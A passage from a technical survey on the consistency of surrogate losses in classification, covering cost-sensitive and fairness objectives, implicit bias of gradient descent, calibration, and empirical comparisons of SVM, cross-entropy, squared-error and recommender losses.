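With two classes, let a missed positive cost 1 − α and a false alarm cost α. The best rule predicts +1 when its probability η is above α. For losses L₁ and L₋₁ on the two labels, both convex and differentiable at zero, *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives the exact condition for consistency, due to Scott: L₁′(0) < 0, L₋₁′(0) > 0 and

αL₁′(0) + (1 − α)L₋₁′(0) = 0.

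Under this equation, the conditional risk has zero slope at a score of zero when η = α, the value at which the best decision changes. Logistic loss with weights 1 − α and α satisfies the equation.

The same paper, from November 2026, extends this test to objectives that trade accuracy against equal treatment of two groups. The objective subtracts λ times a second cost, which measures how badly the predictions would serve as guesses of group membership. For equal selection rates, when the classifier does not see the group, the best rule predicts +1 if

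η − α − λ(η̄ − ᾱ) > 0,

where η̄ is the probability that a person with these features belongs to the first group, and ᾱ is a cost parameter for that group. Take η = 0.549, the share of class 1 when class 3 is left out, with α = ᾱ = 0.5. The accuracy term alone favours +1. With λ = 0.2 and η̄ = 0.9, the left side is −0.031 and the best prediction becomes −1. Consistency here depends on the accuracy and fairness surrogates jointly, so two losses that each pass their own test can fail in combination.

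### Top-k error

Cross-entropy also suits top-k error, because the scores that minimise it rank the classes by probability. In the running example, the best two-class list is classes 1 and 2, with an error of 0.18. When annotators record a fifth of class 1 as class 2, the model ranks class 2 first, but its two-class list is still right. With weights (1, 1, 3), the list becomes classes 3 and 1, and the error rises to 0.37.

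Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, claim that for measures truncated at k, a ranking that is optimal at a larger k is also optimal at a smaller one. This can hold for measures that depend on the order within the list, but it fails for top-k error and for their own example of precision@k, the share of the top k items that are relevant. For example, if class 1 is the most probable and class 2 the second most probable, ranking class 2 first is optimal at k = 2 but not at k = 1.

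### Whole-sequence accuracy

Suppose a two-symbol output is AA with probability 0.3, AB with 0.3 and BB with 0.4. The first symbol is A with probability 0.6, and the second is B with probability 0.7. Predicting the most probable symbol at each position gives AB, which is entirely correct 30% of the time. Predicting the most probable sequence, BB, is entirely correct 40% of the time.

Choosing one symbol at a time, given those already chosen, doesn't help. A is the most probable first symbol, and after A the two continuations each have probability ½, so either choice gives a sequence with probability 0.3.

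When a model predicts each symbol from the previous ones, its cross-entropy summed over positions is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the whole sequence. The population minimiser therefore has the right sequence probabilities, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for each of AA and AB and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for BB. Only the decision rule needs to change, so that it compares whole sequences instead of symbols. This is easy with three candidates, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so practical systems search only some of them.

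The best prediction also depends on how partly correct predictions are scored. AB gets 0.7 symbols wrong on average and BB gets 0.9 wrong, so AB is better when the score is the share of correct symbols.

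## From the population guarantee to trained networks

Consistency describes the exact minimiser of the population risk. A trained network roughly minimises the average loss on a finite sample, among the functions its architecture can represent. Its zero-one error depends on how much excess cross-entropy remains after training.

### Three sources of excess risk

Let R(h) be the population cross-entropy of a scoring function h, R* the lowest value over all functions, and R_H the lowest value in the hypothesis class H. Let ĥ be the member of H with the lowest average loss on the training set. If training returns h, then

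R(h) − R* = [R_H − R*] + [R(ĥ) − R_H] + [R(h) − R(ĥ)].

| Term | Name | What makes it shrink |
|---|---|---|
| R_H − R* | approximation error | a class H that grows until it can come close to any function |
| R(ĥ) − R_H | estimation error | more data, with H growing slowly enough compared with the data |
| R(h) − R(ĥ) | optimisation error | an algorithm that gets close to the lowest training loss |

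The square-root bound applies to the sum of the three errors. If they are 0.002, 0.002 and 0.001 nats, the excess zero-one error is at most 0.10, and eliminating the optimisation error of 0.001 would lower the bound only to 0.089. The optimisation error can also be negative, because a network whose training is stopped early may have a lower population risk than ĥ.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári give a combined guarantee, which they credit to Steinwart. With high probability, the excess zero-one error is at most

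δ⁻¹(T(n) + R_H − R*),

where δ⁻¹ is the inverse of the calibration function and T(n) bounds how far the trained function's surrogate risk lies above R_H after n examples. T(n) covers estimation and optimisation together, so the guarantee holds for any algorithm with such a bound, not only for exact minimisation of the training loss. If H stays fixed as n grows, the approximation error stays too, and the bound never reaches zero.

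Support vector machines can meet all three requirements. Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) showed in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification* that an SVM with the consistent Lee-Lin-Wahba loss approaches the Bayes error on every distribution as the training set grows, provided that it uses a universal kernel, which lets it approximate any continuous function, and that its regularisation weakens at a suitable rate. Training is a convex problem, so the optimisation error is negligible.

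Neural networks are harder to analyse. Widening a network reduces its approximation error, but the training problem is not convex, so no general theorem bounds the optimisation error. The usual way to bound the estimation error is to show that training loss and population loss are close for every function in H at once. This method fails if H contains functions that fit arbitrary labels, because their training loss is near zero however badly they predict new examples.

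### When the network fits every training label

A network that can fit all its training labels can bring its training cross-entropy as close to zero as we like by scaling up its scores, but the loss is never exactly zero while the scores are finite.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that, when a linear two-class model can separate the training data, its weights must grow without limit for the loss to approach its infimum. If some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly, the inner product of w* with the gradient of the loss is a sum of strictly negative terms, one per example. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights.

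In this situation, consistency no longer distinguishes between losses. The Crammer-Singer loss, for example, fails only where no class has a majority, and in such a training set the recorded label of each input always has a majority. Squared error, cross-entropy and all the hinge losses therefore reach zero training error. Networks trained with different losses can still make different predictions at new inputs, depending on which of the many perfect fits the training algorithm reaches.

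### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Soudry and colleagues identified that fit for linear models trained with the logistic loss. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- A linear rule without an intercept classifies every training example correctly.
- The loss is smooth, decreases towards zero, and has a slope that shrinks exponentially for large margins, as the logistic loss does.
- Gradient descent uses a fixed step size below a limit set by the data and the curvature of the loss.

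From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This is the solution of an SVM that allows no training errors. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, so the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin.

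The exponential slope explains the result. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each weighted by roughly e^(−margin). As the margins grow, the inputs with the smallest margins dominate the sum, so the weights become a combination of these inputs, which are the support vectors of the SVM.

The training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w(t) and the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

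A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 3), both with label +1. With the exponential loss, weights that start at zero and very small steps, the weights at training time t are

w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ⅓ log(1 + 9t),

and the maximum-margin direction is (1, ⅓). The test set has four examples. Three are at (1, 1), two with label +1 and one with label −1, and the fourth is at (−1, 2.2) with label −1.

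| Training time t | Training loss | Angle from maximum-margin direction | Test error | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.011 | 7.7° | 50% | 1.95 |
| 10⁴ | 0.00011 | 4.0° | 25% | 3.34 |
| 10⁸ | 0.000000011 | 2.0° | 25% | 6.33 |

The training error is zero throughout. At t ≈ 420 the boundary has turned far enough to put (−1, 2.2) on the correct side, which brings the test error down to its lowest possible value. The training loss is already below 0.003 by then. The test cross-entropy rises because of the one example at (1, 1) with label −1. No classifier can get all three examples at (1, 1) right, and the loss on the one labelled −1 grows in proportion to log t as the model becomes more confident.

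The theorem extends to several classes. On separable data, gradient descent on softmax cross-entropy converges in direction to the smallest weights that give the correct class a score at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example. The Crammer-Singer and Weston-Watkins losses are both zero exactly when these margins hold, so hard-margin SVMs based on either loss have the same solution. Softmax cross-entropy, which is consistent, therefore leads to the same classifier on such data as these two inconsistent losses.

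The limit depends on the algorithm as well as the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes the limit. They prove the result for deep networks only when a single layer is trained in a restricted setting.

### Why test cross-entropy can rise while test error falls

Trained networks show the same pattern as the example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) plots test cross-entropy and test error for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Both dropped when the learning rate was reduced at epoch 250, but the cross-entropy then rose for the rest of training while the error fell from 29% to 27%. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), the test cross-entropy of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 rose markedly after epoch 150. The paper traces the rise to misclassified test images. After the training error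 reaches zero, training continues to raise the probability of the recorded labels, and the resulting confidence increases the cross-entropy wherever the prediction is wrong.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), language models that generate text one token at a time also kept improving on multiple-choice benchmarks after their validation cross-entropy had started to rise. The model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, so accuracy can improve even as the losses rise. For example, if the loss of the correct option rises from 20 to 24 nats while that of the best wrong option rises from 21 to 27, the correct option's lead grows from 1 nat to 3. The measured gap between correct and incorrect options did widen, whether or not the benchmark resembled the training data. Code generation performance eventually declined, but typically only after validation loss had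 started to rise.

Pu and colleagues argue more generally in *Beyond Surrogates* that consistency describes the limit, not the rate of convergence. Two measures that the same loss optimises in the limit can therefore move in opposite directions during training. For example, a recommender system can get better at ordering items far down the list while its top results get worse.

Validation cross-entropy is therefore an unreliable guide to when to stop training if only the error rate matters. Overconfidence does harm when a system uses the predicted probabilities. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies language models that sample N answers to a mathematics problem and succeed if any is correct. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made the models too confident in their most likely answer, which lowered the success rate over N attempts. An objective that limits this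 confidence, more strictly for larger N, reduced the effect. Early in training, gradient steps on problems of every difficulty helped, but continued training on easy problems could do harm.

The running example shows why zero-one error misses this. If a model draws N answers from its softmax probabilities q, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − Σₖ pₖ(1 − qₖ)^N.

For N = 2 and p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), the chance that at least one draw from q is correct is 0.45 when q = (1, 0, 0) and 0.60 when q = p. The maximum is 0.62, at q = (0.55, 0.45, 0). All three models have the same argmax and the same zero-one error of 0.55. With two draws, the chance of failure equals the conditional risk of the savage loss, so the best q minimises that loss. Cross-entropy is consistent for the single best answer, but minimising it does not maximise the chance that one of two sampled answers is correct.

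### Multiclass SVMs compared

If consistency determined performance, consistent losses should beat inconsistent ones, all else being equal. Doğan and colleagues compared the test accuracy of nine SVMs, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. They tuned each SVM's regularisation (and, for Gaussian kernels, the kernel width) by cross-validation. The table shows results for four of the losses on some of the data sets.

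| Data set and kernel | One-vs-all | Weston-Watkins | Crammer-Singer | Lee-Lin-Wahba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent loss? | no | no | no | yes |
| Car, Gaussian | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Vehicle, Gaussian | 84.9% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Abalone, Gaussian | 26.9% | 27.5% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Letter, linear | 63.7% | 69.4% | 76.6% | 12.8% |
| USPS digits, linear | 94.5% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 78.2% |
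| News-20, linear | 85.4% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 86.7% |

With Gaussian kernels, most accuracies were similar. The clearest exception among these four losses is Crammer-Singer on Abalone, where even the best accuracy is 27.5%. Few Abalone inputs are likely to have a majority class, so the majority condition probably fails there. With linear models, the losses did not rank as consistency would suggest on most data sets, and the consistent loss did far worse on Letter. That loss requires each score to be close to a fixed target, which a linear function of a few features often cannot achieve. On News-20, which has extremely many features, the consistent loss was slightly more accurate.

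Doğan and colleagues also built a problem with known class probabilities. The inputs lie on a circle divided into three unequal sectors, one per class, and a linear rule can classify them optimally. When they reassigned 90% of the labels at random, the probabilities in each sector became 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The Crammer-Singer SVM guessed at random at every strength of regularisation, as expected from the majority condition. The Weston-Watkins SVM succeeded, which fits the earlier condition that the second-highest of three probabilities must be below one third. The Lee-Lin-Wahba SVM failed with and without the noise, even though its loss is consistent, because its scores were restricted to linear functions.

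An SVM can even approach the Bayes error with an inconsistent loss. Doğan and colleagues proved this for the one-vs-all and Weston-Watkins losses with very strong regularisation and a Gaussian kernel that narrows slowly as the training set grows. Every training example then gets the same weight. Apart from a term shared by all classes, the score of a class at x is proportional to a sum of Gaussians centred on that class's training inputs. This sum estimates how many examples of the class lie near x, so the most probable class gets the highest score.

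No choice of regularisation does the same for the Crammer-Singer loss. If there is only one possible input, with class probabilities (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), zero weights minimise both the loss and the penalty on large weights, so all three classes get the same score.

### Squared error against cross-entropy

Squared error and cross-entropy are both consistent, with the same square-root bound, so consistency does not predict which will perform better. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compared them on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, averaging over five random initialisations. Squared error performed as well or better on 22 of the tasks.

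| Task and model | Measure | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC), BERT | accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Text prediction (enwik8), Transformer-XL | accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Speech recognition (Librispeech), VGG+BLSTM | word error | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Hui and Belkin changed more than the loss. For squared error, they raised the learning rate and removed the softmax layer, which slowed training. They took all other settings from earlier work that had tuned them for cross-entropy, which favours cross-entropy. They also trained the squared-error networks for longer on some tasks. With the same number of epochs as cross-entropy, squared error had a word error of 10.3% on Librispeech, so more than half of its advantage there came from longer training.

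For most tasks with 42 or more classes, they also rescaled the squared error to

(1/K)[a(s_y − M)² + Σ sⱼ²], summing over j ≠ y,

with a = 15 and M = 30 on ImageNet. Minimising the conditional risk gives

sₖ = aMpₖ / (1 + (a − 1)pₖ),

which increases with pₖ, so the rescaled loss is still consistent. In the running example, the minimising scores are about (27.7, 26.9, 23.0). The rescaling is thus a change to optimisation that leaves the population prediction alone.

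Hui and Belkin also cite a 2021 proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that in some models with more parameters than training examples, minimising the hinge loss and the squared error gives the same classifier. Here too, fitting every training label removes the difference between losses. Hui and Belkin ran their experiments before today's large language models existed, and they caution against concluding that one loss suits vision and another suits language.

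### Losses for thousands of classes

Pu and colleagues compared softmax-family losses for recommender systems on three data sets with between 3,307 and 63,001 items. The table gives results for three kinds of model on the smallest data set, which contains film ratings. Matrix factorisation scores an item by the inner product of a user vector and an item vector, SASRec uses the sequence of a user's past choices, and LightGCN uses the network of links between users and items. The score is NDCG@20, which is higher when relevant items appear near the top of a list of 20. Each entry uses the best of three learning rates.

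| Loss | Matrix factorisation | SASRec | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.266 | 0.165 | 0.228 |
| Sparsemax | 0.254 | 0.149 | 0.170 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.121 |
| Rankmax | 0.285 | 0.179 | 0.121 |
| Sampled softmax | 0.265 | 0.152 | 0.236 |
| Hierarchical softmax | 0.120 | not tested | not tested |

Entmax-1.5 is a compromise between softmax and sparsemax, and Rankmax sets its threshold according to the score of the correct item. Pu and colleagues prove that the first four losses in the table are consistent, but the results differ by up to a factor of nearly two, and the order of the losses changes with the model. Rankmax was the best of the six with matrix factorisation and SASRec but tied for last with LightGCN. Pu and colleagues attribute the failures of the sparse losses to competing items that receive probability zero and so contribute no gradient.

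Sampled softmax replaces the sum over all classes with a sum over a random sample, and becomes consistent only as the sample grows. Its results improved steadily as the number of sampled items increased from 5 to 100. With matrix factorisation, NDCG@20 rose from 0.250 to 0.264 on the film data and from 0.061 to 0.085 on a data set with 40,981 items.

Hierarchical softmax arranges the classes as the leaves of a tree and multiplies the probabilities of the branches that lead to each leaf. Pu and colleagues list it as inconsistent and attribute its poor result to this and to a poor fit between the tree and the model. With one label per input, however, minimising the loss recovers the true probabilities if the scores are unrestricted. In the running example, the minimum gives class 1 a probability of 0.45 at the first branch and class 2 a probability of 0.37/0.55 ≈ 0.67 at the second, where only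 classes 2 and 3 remain. Multiplying along each path gives (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). The poor result of hierarchical softmax is therefore not clear evidence that consistency matters.

The comparison also tests zero-one consistency only indirectly, because NDCG@20 measures the quality of a ranking rather than the correctness of a single prediction. Every model had only 64 features per item, far fewer than K − 1, so the guarantees for unrestricted scores did not apply.

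### Certifying the error of a trained network

A calibration function could bound a trained network's error if the excess cross-entropy were known, but it usually is not. The error is also at most the whole cross-entropy divided by log 2. Both approaches need a bound on population loss that holds for the trained network.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound the error directly with the help of a second, simpler model. They call it a surrogate, but it is a surrogate for the network and not for the loss. If the network f is wrong on an input, then either the simpler model h is wrong there too or the two models disagree. Therefore

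error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Existing theory can bound the error of h because h is simple or depends on only part of the training data. The disagreement can be estimated from a sample of unlabelled inputs. The method then uses the highest disagreement rate compatible with the observed count at the chosen confidence level.

The table gives bounds that hold with probability 0.99 for a small network on MNIST handwritten digits and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

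| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Disagreement bound, h trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Disagreement bound, h compressed to a few dozen bytes of trained weights | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Earlier bound based on a partition of the inputs | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Earlier bound based on the size of the weights | about 3 × 10⁸ % | about 4 × 10²¹ % |

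Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%, so the earlier bounds give almost no information. Bazinet and colleagues link the enormous values in the last row to training with cross-entropy, which increases the size of the weights. Soudry and colleagues analysed this growth.

Bounding the error through cross-entropy gives much weaker certificates than bounding it directly. Bazinet and colleagues also bounded a slightly smoothed version of the cross-entropy, by 0.074 nats on MNIST and 0.686 on CIFAR-10. Dividing these bounds by log 2 gives error bounds of 10.7% and 98.9%, compared with 1.79% and 17.36% from the direct method.

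The tightest bounds come from training h on a random subset and checking it on the remaining labelled examples, which is essentially a test-set bound for h. If 10,000 fresh labelled images are available, it is better to check f itself. If its measured error on them is 5.84%, its true error is at most about 6.4% with the same confidence. The disagreement method is useful when there are no labels to spare, or when replacing an existing model with one that takes fewer resources to run. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues certified that storing the weights with 4 bits each raises the error by at most about two percentage points.
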